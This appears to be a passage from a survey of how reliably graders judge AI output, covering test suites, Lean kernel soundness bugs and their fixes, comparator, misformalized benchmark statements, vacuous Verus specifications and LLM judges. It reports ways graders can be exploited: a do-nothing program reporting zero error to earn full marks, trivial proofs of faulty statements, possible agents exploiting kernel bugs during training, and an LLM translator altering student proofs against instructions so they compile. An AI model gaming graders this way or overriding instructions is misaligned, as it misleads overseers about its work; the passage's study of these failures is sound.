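The models could test their graders before submitting them, but testing often failed to expose mistakes. The researchers examined 16 graders that had rejected correct solutions. For eight, the model had tried only solutions that the mistaken check happened to allow. For the other eight, it had never gotten a correct solution to pass.

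Yin and colleagues had to drop 45 of their original 267 tasks because of faults in the existing benchmarks' graders. In 35 of those tasks, the grader counted skipped tests as passed.

Feedback on labeled examples can improve the checks a language model writes. In Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), *AutoPyVerifier*, a model writes small Python checks, sees examples that they wrongly accepted or rejected, and revises them. On a set of function-calling tasks, this raised the F1 score of GPT-5.4's checks from 30.1 to 85.1. (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 100.) The higher score was measured on the same examples that guided the revisions. The improvement didn't carry over to another model's outputs, where the same checks scored 49.7 both before and after revision.

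### What determines the direction of error

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a grader's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. Yao and colleagues help explain why this holds for tests by distinguishing what the tests check, what the task requires, and everything the reference solution does. Tests that check less than the task requires let wrong programs through. The same suite can also reject correct programs if it checks for something that the reference solution does but the task doesn't require.

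The flaws in a test depend partly on what its author knew when writing it. Developers who test their own fix know how it works and can easily write tests that depend on its details. Such tests do no harm in the developers' own project but are unfair to someone who hasn't seen the fix. Benchmark authors who write tests before any model has attempted the task can't foresee every shortcut a model might take. A model that writes a grader from the instructions alone may mistake one way of doing the task for the only way.

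Requiring a program to pass every test also favors rejection when the tests are unreliable, because one bad test is enough to reject a correct program, while a wrong program is accepted only if every test misses its fault. If each of 20 tests had an independent 2% chance of rejecting a given correct program, the suite would reject it 33% of the time.

In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) had coding agents restore broken scientific software and rebuild engineering programs from public specifications. While building and checking their graders, they found 28 defects, of which 24 caused false rejections, 2 caused false acceptances and 2 were of other kinds. Four numerical tolerances were too tight for the method prescribed in the task to meet. In another case, the reference answers included a scale factor that the specification never defined.

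One of the two false acceptances came from a rule that gave full marks for passing 90% of the cases. A circuit design program passed with 12 of 13 designs right, even though there was proof that the remaining one was wrong. The other false acceptance came from a grader for a fluid simulator, which accepted an error measure that the program reported about itself. A 134-line program that simulated nothing could earn full marks by copying formulas from the specification and reporting an error of zero. The remedy was to recompute such measures from the program's output.

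People investigate failures more than passes, as noted earlier for answer keys, and this may partly explain the ratio of 24 to 2. The researchers at first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases. One of their warning signs was several models independently giving the same "wrong" answer, which exposed the undefined scale factor. Agreement between models isn't proof, though, because in another case four models agreed on an area that differed from a correct reference. The program that prepared the reference had repaired a self-intersecting shape before measuring it, and the grading code had not.

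## What a formal verifier guarantees

A formal verifier requires a machine-checked proof, whereas tests only sample a program's inputs. Much of the recent evidence about how well formal verification works comes from Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that mathematicians and AI companies use to write such proofs.

### How a proof assistant grades

The task is a formal statement, and the output is a proof of it. In this small example, the first line states that adding two natural numbers in either order gives the same result:

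```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  exact Nat.add_comm a b
```

The second line proves the statement by citing a theorem from Lean's library. A model could instead write `omega`, which runs an automated procedure for arithmetic. Lean users call such commands tactics. Either way, Lean produces a proof term, a full record of the logical steps, and passes it to the kernel, a small program that only checks proof terms. Lean's reference manual explains that bugs in tactics don't threaten soundness, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof term that a faulty tactic produces.

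Changing both plus signs in a + b = b + a to minus signs makes the statement false, because 1 − 0 and 0 − 1 differ. A correct kernel then rejects any proof a model attempts. The grader needs no reference proof, and its verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how strange it looks.

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms that the proof uses, provided that Lean's logic is consistent and the kernel and the software around it work correctly. Under those conditions, α is zero for formal statements. Lean does not check whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant.

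Nobody can prove the consistency of Lean's logic without assuming something else, but mathematicians can relate it to assumptions they already accept. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites Benjamin Werner's 1997 result on the kind of logic Lean uses. Werner showed how to translate standard set theory into such a logic, and a version of that logic into set theory with additional axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore imply one in the extended set theory.

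### Lean's ladder of checks

Lean offers several checks of increasing strictness, and the right one depends on who wrote the proof. Lean's guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. Treating them this way is a sensible default for a grader, especially in training.

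An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean will provisionally treat the theorem as proved. Several of the checks are meant to find such gaps. Each row of the table adds to the protection provided by the rows above it.

| Check | What it adds | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof of this theorem, and the proof itself has no gap | The theorems it relies on have no gaps, nobody has added an unsound axiom, and the authors of imported libraries are honest |
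| `#print axioms` | There are no gaps or unexpected axioms in anything the theorem relies on | The authors of imported libraries are honest |
| lean4checker | The kernel accepts the stored proofs when it checks them again, which exposes theorems that bypassed it the first time | The stored files are well formed, and no code in the project has tampered with the computer or changed what the statement means |
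| comparator | The proof is of the same statement as the one in a trusted file, and the submission's code ran in a sandbox that isolates it from the rest of the computer | Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator and the sandbox have no relevant flaws |

In Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom behind a theorem. The three standard ones are the axiom of choice, an axiom that treats logically equivalent statements as equal, and an axiom about quotients, which treat related objects as the same. Any other axiom is a warning that the proof may have a gap or may have used native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the result. Native evaluation is fast, but it means users must also trust Lean's compiler.

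*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why a proof's list of axioms matters. It presents a bogus proof, a few lines long, that gets blue check marks. The proof relied on a string function that gave one result in Lean's logic and another in compiled code. The kernel had no bug. The list of axioms included one for native evaluation, so anyone who printed the list would have had reason to distrust the proof.

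Lean's *Comparator* is the check designed for grading untrusted proofs. The problem setter writes the theorem in a trusted challenge file, with `sorry` as its proof. The model writes the same theorem with a real proof in a second file. According to its documentation, Comparator builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results as data. It then checks that all the definitions behind the statement are the same in both, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. Without the comparison of definitions, a submission could redefine a term and prove an easier theorem with the same wording.

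Lean's developers built comparator for AIMO, a series of mathematics competitions for AI systems. It also grades submissions to Lean's public leaderboard for AI-written proofs.

Comparator's guarantee is weaker when the model has to supply an answer as well as a proof. Suppose the task is to fill in a blank with "true" or "false" and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. A model could instead fill the blank with the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which would make the equivalence trivial to prove. Comparator would accept this, so according to its documentation, a person or another program should check any answer of this kind.

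### The kernel bugs of 2026

All four checks depend on the kernel, and in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two serious kernel bugs within a week. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean 4.32.1 fixed it on July 22. According to that version's release note (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, so the bug did not affect comparator, which keeps a submission's code away from the kernel.

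The second bug did affect comparator. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was invalid.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained a few days later in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel skipped a check on nested inductive types, a kind of recursive data type. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers posted a fix an hour later, and Lean 4.32.2 (2026) came out the same day.

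Since anything follows from a contradiction, either bug made it possible to "prove" every false statement. By the strict definition, Lean was an unsound grader while the bugs were present. The practical effect was much smaller. Someone writing ordinary Lean would not have triggered the Collatz bug by accident, because another part of Lean catches the faulty definition before it reaches the kernel.

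Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find other mistakes in the kernel. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), published on August 10, list five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five could let a false proof past comparator if the user ran no other kernel. On September 14, Lean 4.34.0 (2026) fixed three soundness bugs that adversarial testing with AI had exposed.

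Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that few such bugs had come to light in earlier years. He attributes the increase to AI models that had become very good at finding bugs. People also began to worry that an AI agent might look for a kernel bug instead of proving the theorem, but Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about training, where an agent would be rewarded for the exploit.

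### Several kernels instead of one

One defense is to check each proof with a second, independently written kernel. Lean's official kernel is written in C++, and the main alternative has been nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Kumar's disproof passed nanoda too, but through an unrelated bug. That bug had already been fixed, but Kumar was using a week-old copy of nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

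De Moura concludes that using independent kernels still works, because the disproof needed a different bug in each, but that users must keep both up to date. This is persuasive for accidental errors, since a faulty proof is unlikely to trigger separate bugs in two programs. It is less persuasive for a deliberate search, which can look for a proof that exploits both bugs.

Kernels can also share a mistake. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, presented in *Lean4Lean* (2024) as the first complete alternative to the official kernel, had the same Collatz bug because it had copied the official handling of inductive types. According to Lean's release notes, nanoda later accepted a false proof that exploited another bug in the official kernel, though the developers believed that lean4lean would have rejected it.

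Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, is more skeptical of independent checkers. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), written two days after the Collatz fix, he says he knows of no case in which one caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. Storing full proofs so that other programs can check them uses a lot of memory, and he doubts that it is worthwhile. He would put less in the kernel instead. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for recursive data types, whereas Isabelle constructs these types from a few basic principles outside its kernel, where a mistake can't create a contradiction. He admits that these constructions are very laborious.

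De Moura partly answered Paulson in a postmortem published two days later, reporting that nanoda caught all the mistakes Selsam found. But those mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, not from a false proof that people had accepted, so Paulson's observation may still have been true. The two proposals are compatible, since a smaller kernel would also be easier to reimplement.

A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker itself is correct. Carneiro had begun such a proof for lean4lean, but in August 2026 it did not yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. Breitner instead supervised Claude, Anthropic's model, as it wrote a new kernel, con-leche, and a proof of its consistency. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. So if set theory is consistent, con-leche's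 algorithm can't accept a proof of a contradiction. The verified kernel is still fast, and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds.

Con-leche still requires some trust. The official kernel checked its consistency proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a bad proof through. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs. To reduce the second risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would then have to affect both versions in the same way to go unnoticed. Since October 2026, Lean has shipped with nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and one command runs all four.

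### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The new kernels soon had a major proof to check. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how he posted a four-page note instead of a paper and released the proof only as Lean source code. The code was 17 million lines long, far more than any referee could read.

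*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), published the next day, certified the proof as correct. It applied four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean.

The first is that the formal statement is right. Alpöge's theorem uses a definition that was already in Mathlib and had been vetted by experts. The definition states that every complex number where the zeta function is zero, other than 1 and the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. To know what the 17 million lines prove, a reader has to understand only this statement and the definitions it depends on.

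The second criterion is that the code compiles, which can be hard to check when a proof is this large. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people reported that the Riemann proof compiled, and they all got the same exported file.

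Third, the code must prove the intended statement. Comparator and a separate tool built into con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's version. Finally, the proof must be valid. To check this, the communities ran the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers on the exported file. No malicious code in the original source could affect these runs.

The mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran his own checks and reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. The exported file is about 62 gigabytes. On large servers, nanoda checked it in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three minutes.

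Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof that was about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. Two were versions of Lean's official kernel.

The checks established that the theorem is true before mathematicians understood the proof. Rubinstein also wrote a guide to the proof with the help of AI models. By November 22 the guide was 265 pages long, but it still depended on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. The kernels had checked every step, which did not require an explanation of the ideas. Formal grading thus lets people rely on a model's proof even when it is too long or unfamiliar for them to judge directly.

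### Correct work that a formal verifier rejects

Whether a formal verifier is complete depends on what counts as the output. If the output is a finished formal proof, false rejections are rare and mostly come from practical limits. In Sutherland's run, lean4lean accepted 175,182 of the Riemann proof's 175,187 files with its default settings. It reached its step limit on the other five and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one data type in the proof. Sutherland recorded this as "declined", not as a rejection.

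Such limits can make the verdict depend on the computer. Until version 4.33.0, Lean's kernel stopped checking a deeply nested proof if it ran out of a type of memory whose size varied between machines, so the same proof could pass on one machine and fail on another. The kernel now uses a fixed limit that the user can raise.

False rejections are much more common when the output is an answer or an argument in ordinary language, because someone then has to find a formal proof of it. A failed search doesn't show that a claim is false. That takes a proof of the claim's negation, and often the grader has neither proof. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that some statements can't be proved or refuted in a system like Lean's if the system is consistent, but most searches fail for more mundane reasons.

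One reason is that automated tools get stuck or run out of time. Lean's `decide` tactic tries to prove a statement by computing whether it is true. Until version 4.33.0, it could add up the numbers from 0 to 7 with a function that worked from the right, but got stuck on one that worked from the left. The total is 28 either way, and a person could have proved it by another method. Verus, the verifier for Rust programs, relies on an automated solver that can time out on a correct program until someone adds intermediate steps.

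Formal proofs are also long. Mathematicians call the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the ordinary proof the de Bruijn factor. In a September 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow suspected that this factor is very large in theoretical computer science, which would explain why so few of the field's theorems had formal proofs. AI is making formal proofs faster to write. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Anthropic's system wrote its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

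A grader that required formal proofs would reject a lot of good mathematics. The Xena post discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. OpenAI later retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. Accepting only papers with Lean code would have excluded those three, but also nearly 400 others, most of which may be correct.

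Some tasks have no formal statement for a model to prove, so a formal verifier can't grade them. In mathematics, this can happen because nobody has formalized the necessary definitions. One proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. Lean's leaderboard avoids this difficulty because it includes only problems that need at most about a page of new definitions. Outside mathematics and software, the obstacle is usually that nobody knows how to state the criteria formally, such as what makes a summary faithful or medical advice good.

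## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A grader with a sound kernel can still be unsound for the original task. If the formal statement does not match the task, the grader will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misformalized the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A faithful version for an even number n would ask for primes p and q with p + q = n. Karazoupis asked, in effect, for p + q − n = 0. The two conditions are equivalent for ordinary integers, but in Lean's natural numbers a subtraction that would go below zero gives zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the second condition for every even n from 6 up. If n is 20, for example, 3 + 3 − 20 = 0.

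All six kernel checks that Karazoupis ran through comparator accepted the proof. The verdicts were correct because the formal theorem is true, but that theorem isn't Goldbach's conjecture. Comparator checks that a submission proves the statement in the trusted file, so it can't detect a mistake in that file.

A mismatch can also arise when people assume a formal proof covers more than it does. The Xena post, in a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mathstodon, counted 290 of OpenAI's October theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

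### How a statement goes wrong

Most faults are accidents of translation. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, give many examples from Lean benchmarks and their audit of them, including these:

| Fault | Intended task | Formal version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing hypothesis | Show that the midpoints between 997 different points include at least 1,991 different points | The points may coincide, and if they all do, there is only one midpoint | False, so no proof exists |
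| Missing condition in the conclusion | Show that a group of order 312 has a certain kind of subgroup for some prime p | p need not be prime, and p = 1 works | Trivial |
| Contradictory hypotheses | Prove a result about a repeating sequence whose shortest period is N | No number below N may be a period, but 0 always counts as one | Any conclusion follows |
| Dropped part | Prove an inequality and determine when equality occurs | Only the inequality | Easier than intended |
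| Lean arithmetic | For t from 1 to 6, show that t² − 12t + 180 equals 160 only at t = 2 | With natural numbers, 4 − 24 is 0, so the formula gives 180 at t = 2 | False |

The contradictory hypotheses came from an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. A model could prove the theorem in a few lines by showing that 0 is a period, which gives a contradiction from which any conclusion follows. The proof required no knowledge of repeating sequences. The fix was to exclude 0 as a period.

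A formal statement that is too weak, or vacuous, lets a model earn credit without solving the task. If the statement is false, the model cannot earn credit, however well it understands the problem. Dropping a hypothesis makes a theorem stronger, so it may become false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' claim that missing content usually makes a problem easier is therefore true mainly of content missing from the conclusion.

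A missing hypothesis can also be harmless. In ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises, the formal version of one linear algebra problem omits the assumption that a space is finite-dimensional. The result still holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which Lean allows, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the assumption essential.

Lean's functions must return a value for every input, so division by zero gives zero, as does the square root of a negative number. Mathlib also assigns a value to the zeta function at 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis excludes 1, so this value does not affect it. If an author forgets such an exclusion, the statement still compiles without a warning.

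### Faults in Lean benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for these problems on a large scale by scanning Lean statements for risky patterns. For example, when one checker finds a subtraction a − b between natural numbers, it tries to prove from the hypotheses that b ≤ a, and flags the subtraction if it can't. Other checkers search for counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and added axioms. They ran the checkers on 13 versions, including forks, of five benchmarks (miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench), which together contain about 10,000 problems.

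The checkers produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 (according to the paper's table) or 399 (according to its text) were mechanically certified, meaning that a machine-checkable certificate shows that the statement is faulty. ProverBench alone had 208 certified issues, and 199 of the findings there were added axioms, which assume a fact without proof.

These totals can't be read as error rates. Seven of the 13 versions are variants of miniF2F, and two of those contain the same statements, so the totals count the same 74 findings twice. FormalMath also appears twice, once in full and once as a subset. Most findings are only warnings. The researchers labeled 55 from ProverBench by hand and found that 42 were real problems. The checkers also miss faults that leave no suspicious pattern, such as a formal statement that omits half of the question.

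Finding those requires comparing the formal statement with the original problem. The researchers asked language models to check 92 problems this way for six types of fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning found 87% of the faults, but only 30% of the faults it reported were real. GPT-5.2 found 91%, and 24% of those it reported were real. Both were best at finding wrong definitions and bad at finding errors of logical structure, such as contradictory premises. If used as graders, they would accept few faulty statements but reject many faithful ones. The 92 problems came largely from known errors, so on a benchmark with fewer errors, an even smaller share of the reported faults would be real.

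Correcting the formal statements raised some scores and lowered others. The researchers repaired 20 unprovable statements, on which two provers had necessarily scored zero, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B then solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B two. In ProofNet, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' pass rates. A benchmark with both kinds of fault can produce a plausible total score even though many individual results are wrong.

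Faulty statements are also more common among the hard problems that a prover solves than among the easier ones. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) reports that 12.4% of the machine-translated statements proved by a small model, Gobble-Prover-4B, were detectably unfaithful. The share was 9.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 75% on the harder AIME 2024. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the second figure is based on few statements. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a faulty version of a hard problem may be easy enough for a weak prover that can seldom prove a faithful one.

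Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved the formal version of the mathematician Paul Erdős's Problem 124, which was weaker than what Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the mistake until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

### Specifications that accept every program

Program verification has the same gap. In Verus, a specification has a precondition P, which defines the permitted inputs, and a postcondition Q, which the output must satisfy. If Q is always true, every program meets it, including one that always returns zero. If P is always false, no input is permitted, so every program passes.

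*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies specifications written by language models. It treats each specification as a grader that accepts an input–output pair if the output satisfies Q whenever the input satisfies P, and compares it with a reference specification, P₀ and Q₀.

- The specification is **sound** relative to the reference if the reference accepts every pair that it accepts. Proving P₀ ⇒ P and Q ⇒ Q₀ is enough to establish this.
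- It is **complete** relative to the reference if it accepts every pair that the reference accepts. Proving P ⇒ P₀ and Q₀ ⇒ Q is enough.

One task was to return a shortest list from a collection. The generated postcondition required the result to be as short as the shortest list but did not require it to belong to the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and still satisfy the postcondition, so the specification is unsound, though it is complete.

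Wang and colleagues used Verus to attempt all four proofs and to test whether P was always false or Q always true. They also ran each specification on a suite of correct outputs, wrong outputs and invalid inputs. They collected 13,716 files, each containing a program, a specification and a proof, from five models and four generation methods, and Verus accepted about half of the files.

Of the 7,081 accepted files that could be evaluated, 42.3% passed every check and 53.5% failed at least one. A good specification can fail a check because Verus doesn't find a proof. Of the files that failed, 44.7% had a concrete counterexample or a provably vacuous condition. If the references are right, about 24% of the accepted files therefore have bad specifications, and the true share could be more than twice as high.

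The example pairs alone were a weak check. They flagged 23.6% of accepted files, but of the files that passed, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

Counting accepted files can also reward vague specifications. In a comparison of two methods using GPT-4o, AutoVerus got 77.0% of its files accepted and StarVerus got 73.4%. But about 13% of AutoVerus's scored postconditions were provably always true, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus.

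Some of the faults were in the references. In 42.5% of the files that the comparison flagged, the generated specification was provably at least as strong as the reference, which suggests that the reference might be missing something. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious references from 762, and reviewers judged 36 of them probably defective. One, for a function that finds the smallest number in an array, didn't require the result to be in the array. All 11 accepted specifications for that task included this requirement, and all 11 had failed the comparison. After the researchers repaired the reference, 10 of them matched it. Because the researchers chose the 61 for being suspicious, the defect rate among them is weak evidence about references in general.

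Without a reference, one can still test how a specification behaves. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) does this for planning problems that a language model has translated into equations. For example, if a larger budget makes the best plan worse, the translation must be wrong. The tests flagged none of the faithful translations and caught 56.1% of the main types of error. Li and Hai call the tests sound because every translation they flag is wrong. As a grader of translations, however, the tests are complete, because they accept every faithful translation, and unsound, because they can also accept a faulty one, such as a translation missing a constraint that never affects the plans under test.

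### Judging the statement and leaving the proof to Lean

In the short essay *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, Miranda (2026) argues that researchers are using LLM judges on the wrong part of mathematics. People use judges because they can't audit long arguments line by line, but a formal proof doesn't need a judge because Lean can check it without relying on another model's opinion. In his view, the hard part of formalizing an argument is translating the theorem faithfully, and proving a given formal statement is more tractable. The judge then only has to decide whether the formal theorem is the one people meant.

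Miranda criticizes QEDBench, a benchmark that used over 1,000 hours of expert grading to test how well models judge proofs written in ordinary language. He thinks it measures a skill that Lean will make unnecessary. He prefers benchmarks like VeriBench, which test whether agents can write a formal theorem that covers everything required, and he says that so far they mostly can't.

The Riemann hypothesis is close to an ideal case for him, because the Lean and Mathlib communities could isolate the statement in a file that imported only Mathlib. Fermat's Last Theorem is similar, with a formal statement only a few lines long. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare the Lean proof's intermediate results with the published papers. Many differed in scope or definition, but none of the differences Asher investigated established a mathematical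 error. These differences don't affect the truth of the theorem, because the kernel checked the whole proof.

Formal statements also have a practical advantage that Miranda doesn't mention. In a benchmark or a training set, experts can vet each statement once and then grade any number of proofs against it, whereas a judge of written proofs can make a mistake on every new attempt.

The argument is weaker where formalization takes a lot of work. A short statement can depend on many earlier definitions. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes a project that had to define the zeta function before it could add a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib. The project also proved standard facts about the function, such as Euler's product formula, which give readers some assurance that the definition is right. In fields without such a foundation, the judge would have to assess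 long chains of new definitions as well as the final statement.

Formal proofs can also take a lot of work. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which many contributors worked from December 2020 to July 2022 to formalize a theorem that the mathematician Peter Scholze wanted checked. This objection is weakening as AI makes formal proofs faster to write.

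Grading the written argument itself raises a different problem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a model translating a flawed proof can change it until Lean accepts it. They argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computable problem. That is a worst-case result and doesn't measure how often ordinary statements go wrong. If the formal statement is faithful, a mismatch between the two proofs doesn't cast doubt on a theorem that Lean has checked, but it does mean that Lean's acceptance can't be used to give the written proof a passing grade.

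*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating them into Lean. Experts found unfaithful translations for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, a small slip such as a missing transpose kept the Lean code from compiling, and the translator fixed the slip to get it to compile, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning. Such repairs are especially harmful in a grader because they hide the errors it is supposed to find.

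### How reliable automatic translation is

Miranda's plan also depends on how often models translate statements correctly and how well judges catch the failures. Translation used to be poor. People judged only 1,142 (30%) of the 3,752 machine translations in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) equivalent to the original.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems on 227 statements from university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced 198 translations that compiled, but only 131 of them passed both judges. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 rejected translations were unfaithful, so at least 27% of those that compiled were unfaithful.

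One of these concerned a set of matrices closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every hypothesis but lacks the identity matrix, which the conclusion requires.

With compiler feedback, the agent produced more translations that the judges accepted, but compilation became a less reliable sign of quality. With no tools, 54 translations compiled and the judges accepted 45 of them (83%). With compiler feedback alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127 of them (63%).

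Recent models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translated the same statements without tools, and over 94% of each model's translations compiled. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these rejections and found that only four were due to translation errors. Opus was partly reviewing its own work, but stronger evidence that the judge was often wrong comes from nine cases in which it graded two translations differently even though Lean could prove them equivalent. Zhang and colleagues did not review the accepted translations, and the textbooks may have been in the models' training data, so the true error rates are unknown.

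As translators improve, false rejections make up a larger share of a judge's rejections because there are fewer wrong translations to reject. If a judge rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% are correct when 1% are wrong.

Judges have improved as well, at least when they have the full context. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked models to mark every mismatch between a statement and its Lean version. The overall verdicts implied by GPT-6 Astra's marks had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful statements) of 93.1%. But when a statement had two or more mistakes, it found all of them only 4.5% of the time. This matters more for repairing a statement than for accepting or rejecting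 it, since fixing only the mistakes it reports would usually leave others behind.

A problem's wording doesn't always determine what its formal version should be. One ProofNet exercise refers to a vector space V without specifying its scalars. The benchmark's formal version used complex numbers, and experts who later reviewed it judged this wrong because the textbook had said earlier that its results covered both real and complex numbers. Feng and colleagues built 85 cases in which the right verdict depended on missing context of this kind. GPT-6 Astra recognized only 28.2% of them as undecidable and usually supplied its own assumption. When given the context for each of the two possible readings, it judged both correctly in 96.9% of cases. A judge of formal statements therefore needs the surrounding definitions and conventions as well as the problem.

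## LLM judges that compare an answer with a reference

Many questions have answers that a rule matcher handles badly and that no test suite or kernel can check. An LLM judge can grade most of them if it has a reference answer, though its verdicts are not guaranteed to be correct. Because it reads the question, it can accept equivalent answers that a rule matcher misses, such as "90" for π/2 when the question asks for an angle.

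### How a judge produces a verdict

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes the standard procedure as v = LLM(q, r, c), where q is the question, r the reference, c the candidate answer and v the verdict. In practice, a program inserts the question, reference and answer into a template of fixed instructions. The template in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tells the judge to compare only the final answer with the reference, ignore differences in formatting, and output NO if the solution is unclear or incomplete.

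Suppose a question asks how long a journey takes, the reference is "3 hours", and a model answers "180 minutes". The judge reads the template, filled in with the question, reference and answer, as a single text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If "YES" is the most probable token, the judge outputs it, and a parser converts that output into an acceptance or, in training, a reward of 1.

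Templates give the judge different instructions. The one in *OpenResearcher* (2026) has the judge copy out the final answer, explain whether it differs meaningfully from the reference, and then write "yes" or "no" in a labeled field. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), the verdict is a letter, and only "A" earns a reward. One template in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) omits the question and allows for rounding, so that 6.69 matches 6.7. The judge has to interpret this written tolerance, whereas a rule matcher's code applies the same formula every time.

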